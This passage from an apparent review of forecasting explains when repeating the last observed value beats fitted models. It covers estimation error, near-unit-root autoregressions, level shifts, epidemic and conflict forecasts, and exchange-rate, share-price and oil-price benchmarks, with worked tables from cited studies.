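Every result so far assumes that the future slope resembles the past one. Under the condition from the opening section, a forecast beats the last value only if its predicted change is less than twice the actual change. Ignoring estimation error, extending the past slope therefore wins only while the future slope stays above half the past slope. A forecast that uses half the past slope still wins while the future slope is above a quarter of the past slope.

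For the economy that grew by 2 per cent a year for 40 years, the root mean squared errors of forecasts ten years ahead depend on how the economy grows after that.

| Average growth in the next ten years | Last value | Half the slope | Whole slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23.7 | 16.4 | 14.1 |
| 1% | 16.1 | 13.0 | 17.3 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 16.4 | 24.5 |
| −2% | 23.7 | 32.7 | 42.4 |

If growth stops, extrapolating the full slope gives nearly twice the error of repeating the last value. The past t-statistic of 3.2 doesn't reduce this risk, because it measures how precisely the forecaster estimated the old slope.

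Ebrahim and El-Kotory simulated an S-shaped trend that climbs from about 20 and levels off near 200. With 48 observations, the curve was still rising when the forecasts began, and repeating the last value over the next 12 steps gave an error 5.65 times that of the best method. In another run, with 200 observations, the curve had already flattened when the forecasts began, and they covered 48 steps.

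| Method | MASE on the plateau | Forecast at step 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 1.11 | near 200 |
| ARIMA, automatically chosen | 2.51 | |
| Chronos-2 | 5.30 | 146 |
| TimesFM-3 | 8.37 | 128 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 12.22 | 98 |

All three pre-trained models forecast a decline, although nothing in the series indicated one. Ebrahim and El-Kotory could not determine why. They advise checking long forecasts from these models against the recent level of the series before using the forecasts.

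Something similar happened with real data. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory forecast 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a few series raised TimesFM-3's average error because the model extrapolated their recent movements too far. For example, after the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, it forecast that rates would keep falling by much more than they did. A central bank cuts rates for a while and then stops, so a recent slope is a poor guide to the next year and a half.

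Some trends last. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, and by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. The inflation-adjusted price of coal, by contrast, moved within a factor of about three over 150 years and had no long-run trend. Across the technologies they studied, trends sometimes broke, but not so often or so sharply that extrapolation stopped working.

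## Short histories and sudden shifts: why a correct model can lose

A slope, like any other parameter, is worth using in a forecast only if the history is long enough to estimate it well. The last-value forecast has no parameters to estimate. A model of the right form can lose to it because the history is too short or because the series has changed since the period used to fit the model.

### What two estimates cost

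Take the simplest model with a stable mean, the first-order autoregression:

yₜ₊₁ = μ + ρ(yₜ − μ) + eₜ₊₁.

The shocks e are unpredictable and have variance s². A forecaster who knew μ and ρ would have a mean squared error of s². The last value leaves out the expected return towards the mean, which adds (1 − ρ)²σ² to that error. Since σ² = s²/(1 − ρ²), the excess is

(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) × s².

A real forecaster has to estimate μ and ρ from T observations. As a rule, each estimated parameter adds about s²/T to the squared error of a one-step forecast, so the fitted model has an excess of about 2s²/T. The last value wins when (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) is below 2/T, which means

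ρ > (T − 2)/(T + 2), or roughly ρ > 1 − 4/T.

With 40 observations the threshold is about 0.90, and with 200 it is 0.98. The table gives the fitted model's relative root-mean-square error under this approximation.

| ρ | Last value's excess (share of s²) | Fitted model's relative error, T = 40 | Fitted model's relative error, T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
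| 0.9 | 5.3% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 1.02 | 1.00 |

Near the threshold, the choice between the model and the last value matters little when the model has only two parameters, but estimation error grows with every parameter added. If ρ is 0.8 and an analyst with 40 observations adds eight irrelevant predictors, estimating the ten parameters raises the expected squared forecast error by about 10/40, or 25 per cent, of s². That is more than twice the increase from using the last value, which ignores the mean.

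### Why the rule weakens near a random walk

The 2/T figure comes from theory for series that cross their mean many times. When ρ is close to 1, a series of 50 observations may cross its true mean once or not at all, and the standard least-squares estimate of ρ is then too low. Any series lies partly above and partly below its own sample average, so even a wandering series seems to keep returning to it.

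In *The Out-of-sample Performance of an Exact Median-Unbiased Estimator*, Medel and Pincheira (2015) measured this bias by simulation. With ρ = 0.99 and 50 observations, the typical estimate was as much as 0.097 too low. An estimate of 0.89 implies that half of any departure from the mean disappears in 6 periods, when it actually takes 69.

They then compared forecasts 1 to 120 steps ahead from the least-squares model, the last value, a model with a corrected estimate of ρ, and an equal mix of the corrected model and the last value. They label their ratios as root mean squared errors, but some are too low to be possible on that measure and closely match theory for mean squared errors. The table therefore shows the square roots of their ratios, as errors relative to the last value at 12 steps ahead.

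| ρ | Least squares, 50 observations | Equal mix, 50 observations | Least squares, 200 observations | Equal mix, 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.975 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

The rule puts the break-even points at 0.92 for 50 observations and 0.98 for 200, close to the simulated ones. But when the model loses, it loses by much more at 12 steps ahead than at one, because the forecast compounds the error in ρ. With 50 observations, some estimates of ρ are above 1, and the forecasts then grow without bound. At 96 steps ahead and ρ = 0.99, least squares had more than 200 times the mean squared error of the corrected model.

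Hansen (2010), in *Averaging estimators for autoregressions with a near unit root*, worked out the theory for this region by writing ρ as 1 − c/T and holding c fixed as the history grows. For a series that starts at its mean, the last value's excess error is then

c(1 − e⁻²ᶜ)/2 × s²/T.

At c = 4 this equals 2s²/T, which again gives the threshold of 1 − 4/T. However, the error added by estimation is no longer constant. For a model with a fitted trend, Hansen found that the average excess error over the sample rises from 3s²/T when ρ is well below 1 to 7.3s²/T when ρ equals 1. The random walk with drift therefore beats the fitted model whenever c is below 8.5, rather than below 6 as a constant 3s²/T would imply. This means any ρ above 0.79 in a series of 40 observations, and any ρ above 0.96 in a series of 200.

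*Forecasting unstable processes* reports a compatible result for forecasts made one after another as a series grows. If the series is an exact random walk, the accumulated forecast error due to estimation rises by as much as it would with one more parameter to estimate.

### Testing first, or averaging

Economists often use a test to choose between the two forecasts. The Dickey-Fuller test assumes that the series is a random walk, and rejects that assumption if the estimate of ρ is far enough below 1, relative to its standard error. The forecaster uses the fitted model if the test rejects the random walk, and uses the random walk otherwise.

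Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, simulated series with a trend like that of US output. They varied ρ from 0.5 to 1, the length of the history from 25 to 1,000 observations and the horizon from 1 to 100 steps. For each combination they compared three policies: always fit the model in levels, always use a random walk with drift, or use a unit root test to choose between the two.

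Testing beat always using the random walk at almost every sample size and horizon. When ρ is close to 1, the test rarely rejects the random walk, so the two policies usually give the same forecast. When ρ is far below 1, the test correctly rejects it. Testing also beat always fitting the model over much, but not all, of the range. For quarterly data with 80 to 200 observations, Diebold and Kilian recommend the test if ρ is 0.97 or higher and the fitted model if it is lower. They describe the random walk as insurance against biased and explosive estimates. This insurance is worthwhile when the history is short and the horizon long, so the best forecasting model need not be the true one.

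Hansen warns strongly against such testing. Hansen finds that the test has low risk when ρ is very close to 1 but high risk at moderate distances from 1, where it often fails to reject a random walk that is false by enough to matter. Diebold and Kilian found the same weakness in simulations, where testing did worse than always fitting the model at ρ = 0.9 with small or moderate samples. The two papers disagree partly because Hansen studied only one-step forecasts, while explosive and biased estimates do the most damage at long horizons.

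Hansen's alternative is to average the two forecasts. The fitted model gets the weight

w = 1 − 2/F,

or zero if F is below 2, where F measures how much the fit worsens when the forecaster imposes the random walk. If F is 8, the fitted model gets 75 per cent of the weight and the random walk 25 per cent. This has the same form as the rule for shrinking an estimated slope, with 2 in place of 1 because the model has two extra parameters. Averaging had lower risk than the fitted model at every ρ that Hansen examined, and still reduced the in-sample error by about 15 per cent at c = 20, where the random walk on its own is a poor choice. Medel and Pincheira's equal mix, which needs no calculation, points the same way. With 50 observations, it beat least squares at all four values of ρ in the table.

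### When the mean moves

A long history makes estimation error small, but it also makes it more likely that the series has changed during that time. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry showed in the 1990s that abrupt changes of level are especially damaging to equilibrium-correction models. The review *Forecasting* (2020) notes that most economic forecasting models belong to this class, including autoregressions. These models pull their forecasts back towards a long-run average or relationship, and they keep pulling towards the old one after it changes.

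Suppose the mean of the autoregression jumps from μ to μ + D, and the series jumps with it. Nobody foresaw this, so both forecasts miss by about D in the period of the jump. From then on the last value starts from the new level, and its squared error returns to s² + (1 − ρ)²σ². The model predicts a return to μ while the series returns to μ + D, so each of its one-step forecasts is wrong by an additional (1 − ρ)D on average. Its squared error is

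s² + (1 − ρ)²D².

The factor (1 − ρ)² appears in both expressions and cancels when one compares them. The last value wins if

|D| > σ,

that is, if the shift exceeds one standard deviation of the series around its mean. The same threshold applies at every horizon, because at h steps both excess errors carry the factor (1 − ρʰ)². Here is the unadjusted model's relative error when ρ is 0.8.

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | One step ahead | Five steps ahead |
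|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 1.92 |

The model in this table has the correct ρ, form and mean for all the data before the shift. If the series drifts towards its new mean instead of jumping there, the last-value forecast also lags at first, and it beats the model only as the series approaches the new level.

### Repairing the model

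A forecaster can refit a failing model to the data since the shift, but those data are few. At ρ = 0.8, the last-value forecast has an excess error of s²/9, and a fitted model's excess error of 2s²/T falls below that only after 18 observations.

Demetrescu and Hassler (2013), in *(When) Do Long Autoregressions Account for Changes in Parameters?*, studied autoregressions that use more past values as the sample grows. If the analyst fits such a model to the whole history and ignores a break in the mean, the sum of the estimated coefficients approaches 1, as in a random walk. The misspecified model's forecasts then adapt to the new level, which is also the main strength of the last-value forecast.

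A third repair, intercept correction, adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. For the autoregression, the corrected forecast works out as

yₜ + ρ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁).

The old mean has dropped out. Applying the model to the changes in the series gives the same formula, so intercept correction and differencing are the same method in this simple case. But the latest error contains the latest shock as well as the effect of the shift, so the forecast error becomes eₜ₊₁ − eₜ. Its variance is 2s², which is larger than the variance of the last value's error for any positive ρ. *postshock* (2026), which describes software for adjusting forecasts after a shock, summarises earlier work by Clements and Hendry that also concluded that the correction can reduce bias but increase variance.

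Averaging the errors of the last m periods reduces the added variance to s²/m. This is below the last value's excess once

m > (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ),

which is 9 periods for ρ = 0.8 and 19 for ρ = 0.9. For that long after a shift, a forecaster who knows ρ exactly and knows when the shift happened still does no better than the last value.

Some jumps are temporary. Castle and Clements, in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, also consider measurement errors and one-off impulses at the time of the forecast. Suppose a series with a mean of 100 and ρ = 0.8 records 120 because of a clerical error, then goes back to about 100. The last-value forecast of 120 misses by 20, the autoregressive forecast of 116 by 16, and the intercept-corrected forecast of 136 by 36. Right after a jump, the forecaster cannot tell from the data alone whether it will last.

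### Seven harvests in Sierra Leone

Short annual records combine both problems. *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?* (Fofanah, 2026) used 25 annual values of Sierra Leone's rice yield, from 2000 to 2024. Three machine-learning methods built from decision trees (random forest, gradient boosting and its variant XGBoost) forecast each year from 2018 to 2024 after training on all earlier years. The inputs were 35 statistics on the previous year's crops, measures of rainfall and temperature, or both.

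| Inputs and method | Root mean squared error (kg per hectare) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Climate only, XGBoost | 284 | 0.66 |
| Climate only, linear regression with shrinkage | 370 | 0.87 |
| Last value | 428 | 1.00 |
| Crop statistics and climate, XGBoost | 458 | 1.07 |
| Crop statistics only, random forest | 469 | 1.10 |
| Average of the last three years | 525 | 1.23 |
| Crop statistics only, XGBoost | 529 | 1.24 |

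Every method that used the crop statistics was less accurate than repeating the last value. The likely reason is estimation error, since there were 35 predictors and at most two dozen years of training data. Adding the crop statistics to the climate data raised XGBoost's error by more than half.

The climate-only model's advantage over the last-value forecast depends on two years, 2019 and 2023. Yield collapsed to 786 kg per hectare in 2018 and rebounded to 1,574 in 2019, so the last-value forecast, which repeated the 2018 figure, was 789 too low. In 2023 yield fell, and the forecast was 601 too high. These two errors account for about three quarters of the last-value forecast's total squared error. The climate model's errors in the same years were only 171 and 33.

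For 2018, the last value had an error of 364, against 606 for the other forecast. Fofanah attributes the collapse to institutional causes, such as poor access to fertiliser, that do not show up in rainfall data. The published figures imply that the two forecasts were almost equally accurate over the remaining four years, each with a root mean squared error of about 200.

The comparison also favours the climate model because its inputs include rainfall up to October of the year it forecasts, while the last-value forecast uses nothing later than the previous harvest. Fofanah found that rainfall in May and June mattered most, which suggests that a forecast could be made in July, but the test did not restrict the model to those months. The yields for 2022 to 2024 are estimates by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, not official counts.

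An earlier version of the same study explained 96 per cent of the variance. It used same-year crop figures and a random split of the years, and the result disappeared when Fofanah removed both.

### Nineteen years of enrolments

*Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2026) forecasts a university's new domestic and international student numbers separately, one year ahead, from 19 annual values each. It compares ten versions of pre-trained forecasting models with ARIMA and with using the last value as the forecast. The pre-trained models don't need to be fitted to the enrolment series, so they avoid most of the error that comes from estimating parameters from so few values.

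For domestic students, whose numbers move smoothly, the last value ranked second of the 12 methods. The best model, the smallest version of Chronos-Bolt, had an average absolute error 13.5 students lower than the last value's, when the typical error was several hundred. For international students, whose numbers depend on visa rules and border closures, the best model reduced the error by 40.8 students, from about 210 to 169, a relative error of 0.81. Other pre-trained models reduced it by between 0.7 and 26 students.

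Susnjak and Ranathunga then added outside information, including an index of pressure on the university that language models had scored from 0 to 100 by reading documents from each year. With this index, the smallest Chronos-Bolt's gain on domestic students rose to 50 students, but ARIMA and TimesFM became much worse. The index may also contain hindsight, because past years were scored after the event, and instructions to use only that year's documents cannot remove information about the pandemic already in the models. With so few test years and so many combinations of model and input, some of the best results are probably luck.

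### Epidemics and their turning points

An epidemic is harder to forecast than a harvest in that its growth compounds and then reverses. An invented outbreak with weekly hospital admissions of 100, 150, 225, 250, 200 and 140 shows how this affects two simple forecasting rules. One repeats the last value, and the other assumes that the latest week's growth rate will continue.

| Week | Admissions | Last value's error | Growth rule's error |
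|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 225 | 75 | 0 |
| 4 | 250 | 25 | 88 |
| 5 | 200 | 50 | 78 |
| 6 | 140 | 60 | 20 |

The growth rule has a lower average error than the last value, 46 versus 53, but it is far worse around the peak, when hospitals most need to know whether admissions will keep rising. The last value doesn't predict the peak either, though it overshoots by less.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research groups and compared them with a no-change baseline. The baseline's central forecast was the latest observed value, with a range around it based on the size of past changes. The score measured the accuracy of both the ranges and the central forecasts, so a model could beat the baseline with better ranges alone.

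*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) examined 27 models that forecast deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Two thirds beat the baseline, and a combination of forecasts from different groups was the most consistently accurate. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so reported cases contain information about coming changes in deaths.

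Cases have no such early signal. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that most case forecasts also beat the baseline overall, but were least accurate when cases were changing fast. While the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, ranges meant to contain 95 per cent of outcomes contained fewer than half.

Influenza forecasts had a weaker record at first. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of weekly hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead, made in a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention project. Only 6 of 23 models beat the no-change baseline in the first season, and 12 of 18 did in the second. Confirmed admissions were a new target, so modellers had little history to learn from in 2021–22, although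 the two seasons also differed in size and timing. Even the forecast that combined the models had trouble when admissions changed rapidly.

### Conflicts that have not begun

In forecasting deaths from armed conflict, the last value can score well and still be nearly useless as a warning. Most countries at peace this month will be at peace next month, so a forecast of no change is usually exactly right. But it misses every outbreak, because it predicts zero deaths wherever there were none the month before.

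The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), a research project, ran a competition to predict changes in deaths from armed conflict in Africa. The target was the change in the logarithm of monthly deaths, with one added to each count so that months with no deaths could be included. One of the scores, TADDA, combined the absolute error with a penalty for predicting the wrong direction.

Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) report in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* that the no-change forecast beat every submitted model on this score. They attributed much of its success to the score itself, which often rewards forecasters for predicting changes closer to zero than they expect.

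Plain absolute error creates a similar incentive. Suppose 2 of 100 peaceful countries will each have an outbreak with 100 deaths, a change of 4.6 on the logarithmic scale. An analyst correctly identifies ten countries that each have a 20 per cent chance of an outbreak, and predicts the average change among them, 0.92, for each.

| | No change | Analyst | Analyst's relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
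| Total absolute error | 9.2 | 14.8 | 1.60 |
| Total squared error | 42.6 | 34.1 | 0.80 |

The analyst has narrowed the danger from 100 countries to ten, which would be valuable to an aid agency, yet does much worse than the no-change forecast on absolute error. This is because the median outcome is zero even in the countries at risk, as it is for spare parts that seldom sell. The analyst does better on squared error, though a few very deadly conflicts can dominate that measure. An agency that wants early warning can instead ask for the probability of an outbreak in each country and score that directly. The no-change forecast then amounts to a probability of zero everywhere. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is 0.020, compared with 0.016 for the analyst, where lower is better.

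## Exchange rates, share prices and inflation

Exchange rates and share prices are the best-known cases in which the last value is hard to beat as a forecast. Anyone who can predict a market price can profit by trading on the prediction, and that trading immediately moves the price until the predictable change is gone. Trading doesn't remove predictable changes in inflation this way, but simple rules based on recent inflation have matched elaborate economic models for long periods.

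### Why the last price should be hard to beat

Under the efficient market hypothesis, a price already reflects the information traders have, so only news moves it, apart from the return that investors require for holding the asset. If this is true, and if the required return over a day or a month is tiny compared with the effect of news, then nearly all of a price change comes from news, and no forecast can be much more accurate than the last price.

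The premise about returns holds only over short horizons. Suppose a share has an expected return of 8 per cent a year and moves by about 1 per cent on a typical day. Its expected daily return is then 0.03 per cent, and a forecaster who knew it exactly would have a relative error of 0.9995. Over a year, the expected return is about half the size of the typical change, and the relative error falls to 0.89.

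Currencies have no comparable upward drift. If one currency pays 3 per cent a year more interest than another, in theory it should lose 3 per cent a year against the other, so that investors gain nothing by switching. A risk premium, the extra return investors demand for holding a risky currency, can shrink or reverse that loss. Even without one, the expected loss is only 0.25 per cent a month, while typical monthly changes are 3 per cent.

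The premise about information can also fail if prices adjust slowly. Suppose a tenth of the effect of each day's news reaches the price a day late. Successive daily changes then have an autocorrelation of 0.11, and the best forecast has a relative error of 0.994. The last column of the table gives the record length at which the predictable part would typically be two standard errors from zero.

| Departure from a pure random walk | Best forecast's relative error | Record needed to detect it |
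|---|---|---|
| Share with an 8% annual return, one day ahead | 0.9995 | 16 years |
| Share with a tenth of the news a day late, one day ahead | 0.994 | 16 months |
| Currency with a 3% interest gap, one month ahead | 0.997 | 48 years |

Traders could detect the delay in how prices reflect news in little more than a year, but the predictable move would typically be about 0.1 per cent of the price. If trading costs more than that, the delay can last. *Tests of the Random Walk Hypothesis Against a Price-Trend Hypothesis* (2009) therefore separates the question of whether daily returns are exactly uncorrelated from whether past prices can improve forecasts. Few people believe that the returns are exactly uncorrelated, and researchers have rejected that idea for small stock markets and American commodity futures. But forecasts from past prices have never been substantially more accurate than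 using the latest price as the forecast.

### Meese and Rogoff's test

Economists in the 1970s had models that fitted past exchange rates well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested them on data not used to fit them. They made forecasts one, three, six and twelve months ahead for the dollar's rate against the German mark, the Japanese yen, the British pound and a trade-weighted average of currencies. The data began in March 1973, when the major currencies had just begun to float. The forecasts ran from November 1976 to June 1981, and Meese and Rogoff re-estimated every model each month.

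Three economic models explained the exchange rate by differences between two countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and one of them added accumulated trade balances. The other models were purely statistical, including autoregressions and a system in which every variable depended on past values of all the others. Meese and Rogoff also tried the forward rate, the price at which traders agree today to exchange currencies later.

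An economic model might forecast poorly because the forecasts of its inputs were poor. To rule this out, Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual later values of those inputs. A forecast made in 1978 for 1979 used the money supplies and interest rates of 1979, which no one could have known in 1978. In the main comparison, no model had a lower root mean squared error than the last value for any currency at any horizon. The only forecast of any kind that did was the twelve-month forward rate for the mark.

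Meese and Rogoff suspected that the unstable American demand for money had made the economic models less accurate, so they also tested versions that used price levels instead of money supplies. The table gives the error of the last-value forecast in these tests and the range of the three models' relative errors.

| Dollar against | Last value's error, 1 month | Models' relative errors | Last value's error, 12 months | Models' relative errors |
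|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 3.2% | 1.04–1.19 | 13.0% | 1.17–1.35 |
| Yen | 3.7% | 1.00–1.19 | 18.3% | 1.12–1.19 |
| Pound | 2.6% | 1.00–1.15 | 10.0% | 1.23–1.48 |
| Trade-weighted average | 2.0% | 1.10–1.25 | 8.7% | 1.09–1.21 |

The last value was hard to beat but inaccurate, with an error of 18 per cent for the yen at twelve months. The twelve-month results are weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because the 44 or so overlap and cover less than five years. A few variants did beat the last value. For the yen against the mark, one economic model had an error of 16.0 per cent at twelve months, compared with 19.4 per cent for the last value.

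A companion study by Meese and Rogoff, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), tested whether the models failed because their coefficients were estimated from only a few years of monthly data. It took the coefficients from economic theory and earlier research instead. The models still lost at horizons under twelve months and won only sporadically beyond that. Meese and Rogoff concluded that estimation error could not be the main reason. They considered others, such as shifts in the models' parameters after the oil shocks and poor measures of expected inflation, but did not settle on one. Their follow-up, *Was It Real?* (1985), found that the models did somewhat less badly in the Reagan years.

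### Prices that depend on the distant future

Charles Engel and Kenneth West argued in 2005 that a correct economic model could fail to beat the last value. An exchange rate, like a share price, depends on what people expect later as well as on conditions today. In their model,

price = (1 − b) × (f₀ + b f₁ + b² f₂ + …),

where f₀ is today's value of the economic causes, which economists call fundamentals, f₁ is its expected value next quarter, and so on. The discount factor b, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later quarters get.

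Suppose growth in the fundamentals is persistent, with an autocorrelation of 0.5 from one quarter to the next. A forecaster can then predict part of next quarter's growth, but so can traders, and today's price already reflects their prediction. How much of the price's change remains predictable depends on b.

| Discount factor b | Predictable share of the price change | Best forecast's relative error |
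|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.33% | 0.998 |
| 0.98 | 0.013% | 0.9999 |

Engel and West argued that b is close to 1 for quarterly exchange rates. Even if b were 0.9, a forecaster with exactly the right model would need about 300 years of data to detect its advantage. If the argument is right, exchange rates should help to predict fundamentals, and Engel and West found modest evidence that they do.

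The argument explains the failure of ordinary forecasts better than it explains Meese and Rogoff's result. A correct and complete model that used the true later fundamentals would forecast very well, whatever the value of b, because those fundamentals would reveal the news that moved the price. The economic models used them and still lost, which suggests that money supplies, incomes and interest rates leave out much of what changes traders' expectations.

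### Forty years of attempts

Rossi concluded in a 2013 survey that whether exchange rates can be predicted depends on the choice of predictor, horizon, period, model and test. Successes were most common for linear models with few estimated parameters, and for predictors such as a country's net foreign assets or the rules by which central banks set interest rates. Few of these successes held up across periods and currencies.

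Starting from Rossi's list of papers and adding later ones, Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 published forecast errors, each measured relative to the error of the random walk, which uses the last value as the forecast. The ratios averaged 1.042, so the published forecasts were on average about 4 per cent worse than the last value. The standard deviation was 0.23, and Jackson and Magkonis examined which factors were associated with better results.

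Purchasing power parity is the idea that exchange rates return, over years, to the level at which goods cost the same in both countries. Models based on it had relative errors about 7 per cent lower than the monetary models that Meese and Rogoff had tested. Each extra year of forecast horizon lowered the relative error by about 2 per cent. Both results fit a slow return to a long-run average, which is almost no help in forecasting next month's rate but more help in forecasting the next few years. Nonlinear models did about 5 per cent worse than simple linear ones, perhaps because they had more parameters to estimate and gained little from them.

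Zhang (2024), in *Movement-Prediction-Adjusted Naïve Forecast*, reviews the financial literature and reports that statistical, machine-learning and deep-learning methods have typically failed to beat the last value. The review cites Imad Moosa and Kelly Burns, who argued in 2014 that claims of beating it often depend on added dynamics and lack a rigorous statistical test. If a modeller adds the latest exchange rate to a model's inputs, the forecast becomes mostly the last value, with a similar error. A narrow win is then weak evidence that the economic variables helped, and without a significance test it may be luck.

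### Predicting the direction

In *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle*, Moosa and Burns (2015) also object to how Meese and Rogoff measured forecast accuracy. They argue that the random walk is unbeatable only on measures that depend solely on the size of the errors. A trader may care more about whether a currency will rise or fall, and the last value can't help with that because it predicts no change.

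A model can be useful for predicting direction and still have much larger errors than a forecast that repeats the last value. Suppose a price moves up or down by 1 unit every day, and a model predicts the direction correctly 60 per cent of the time but always forecasts a move of 3 units. Its mean squared error is 8.8, compared with 1 for the last value. If the model forecast moves of 0.2 units instead, its mean squared error would be 0.96.

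Zhang's method makes this correction. It takes a direction forecast from any source and computes

forecast = last value ± (2A − 1) × average absolute change,

with a plus sign when the direction forecast is up and a minus sign when it is down. A is the proportion of past directions that the source predicted correctly. At 50 per cent accuracy the adjustment is zero, and at 100 per cent it is a full average move. The adjusted forecast has the lower squared error if the best adjustment for the new period turns out to be at least half the one used. This is the condition from the opening section, that a predicted change must be less than twice the actual one, applied to averages.

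If price changes are normally distributed and the direction of small and large moves is equally easy to predict, the relative error can be calculated from A. The last column gives the number of forecasts needed before accuracy is typically two standard errors above 50%.

| Directions correct | Relative error | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.9999 | 10,000 |
| 55% | 0.997 | 400 |
| 60% | 0.99 | 100 |
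| 70% | 0.95 | 25 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 11 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 4 |

Zhang tested the method on four artificial random walks of 2,500 steps, one with constant variance and three in which the variance changed over time. To simulate direction forecasts of a chosen accuracy, Zhang took the true directions in the last 500 steps and reversed some of them. With 55 per cent correct, the root mean squared error on the constant-variance series fell from 0.961 to 0.957. The gain was significant on only one of the four series at 51 per cent, and on all four from 52 per cent upwards.

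These tests confirm the arithmetic but do not show whether anyone can predict directions reliably. Zhang cites studies that report accuracies of 70 or 80 per cent for share prices, often with news or sentiment data. If a share moves by 1 per cent on an average day, a trader with 80 per cent accuracy would gain about 0.6 per cent a day before costs and more than quadruple the money in a year. Such accuracies are more likely to come from short test periods or leaked information than from a lasting pattern in the market. Zhang also warns that a small gain in accuracy may not cover trading costs, and that direction forecasts can get worse on new data.

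### The averaging trap

Official statistics often record a price as its monthly average, which can make a random walk look predictable. Suppose an exchange rate stands at 100 for the first 15 trading days of June and at 110 for the last six. The June average is 102.9. If the daily rate is a random walk, the best forecast of the July average is the latest daily rate, 110, so repeating the June average gives too low a forecast. The single jump in late June raises the monthly average twice, partly in June and the rest of the way in July.

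Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, described this effect. With two days in each month, the change in the average is half of

e₁ + 2e₂ + e₃,

where the e's are successive daily changes. The next month's change is half of e₃ + 2e₄ + e₅. Both contain e₃, so they have a correlation of 1/6. With n days in a month, the correlation is

(n² − 1) / [2(2n² + 1)],

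which is 0.249 for 21 trading days and approaches 0.25 as n grows.

Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2020), in *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, worked out what this does to forecasts. Let each daily change have variance σ². The last daily price forecasts next month's average with a mean squared error of

(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n) × σ²,

which is 7.5σ² for 21 days. Last month's average adds a further

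(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n) × σ²,

or 6.5σ², because it is out of date by the time the month ends. The last daily price therefore has a squared error 46 per cent lower. The extra 6.5σ² stays the same at longer horizons while the rest of the error grows, so the advantage shrinks to 12 per cent at three months and 3 per cent at a year.

A model that uses only monthly averages can exploit their autocorrelation. The best such model has a root mean squared error about 3 per cent lower than that of a forecast that repeats last month's average, and the gain would be statistically significant in a long enough record. But its error would be about a third larger than that of a forecast that repeats the last daily price, and it would contain no information about the future that the latest price lacks.

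Direction forecasts are just as easy to misread. If the last daily price is above the month's average, the next month's average will probably be higher than this month's. For a random walk, this rule gets the direction right about 74 per cent of the time, which looks impressive compared with the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss.

### Oil prices measured against the right benchmark

Research on oil prices shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. In *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil* (2012), Baumeister and Kilian reported that some models had squared errors as much as 25 per cent lower than those of the no-change forecast at one month and 24 per cent lower at three months. They used last month's average price as the no-change forecast.

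Benmoussa and colleagues repeated several such forecasts for the inflation-adjusted price of American crude oil in 1992–2018, using only data available at the time. They also used the closing price on the last trading day of the month as a forecast, for comparison. The table gives squared errors relative to those from using last month's average as the forecast, so lower is better.

| Months ahead | Last closing price, theory | Last closing price, actual | Autoregression on monthly averages | Autoregression on closing prices | Futures, closing prices |
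|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The actual results follow the theory closely. Using the last closing price instead of last month's average reduced the squared error at one month by 39 per cent. Benmoussa and colleagues note that combining forecasts had gained 12 per cent or less in earlier studies. The closing price also got the direction right 71 per cent of the time.

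When fitted to closing prices, the autoregression improved greatly and had a slightly lower error than the last closing price at every horizon, but Benmoussa and colleagues found that such gains were rarely statistically significant. They also reported the autoregression with whichever number of past values forecast best, which nobody could have known in advance. Only the forecast from futures (contracts to buy oil at a fixed price on a later date) was clearly better than the closing price, at horizons of one and two years. Its root mean squared error was about 6 per cent lower at one year and 10 per cent lower at two.

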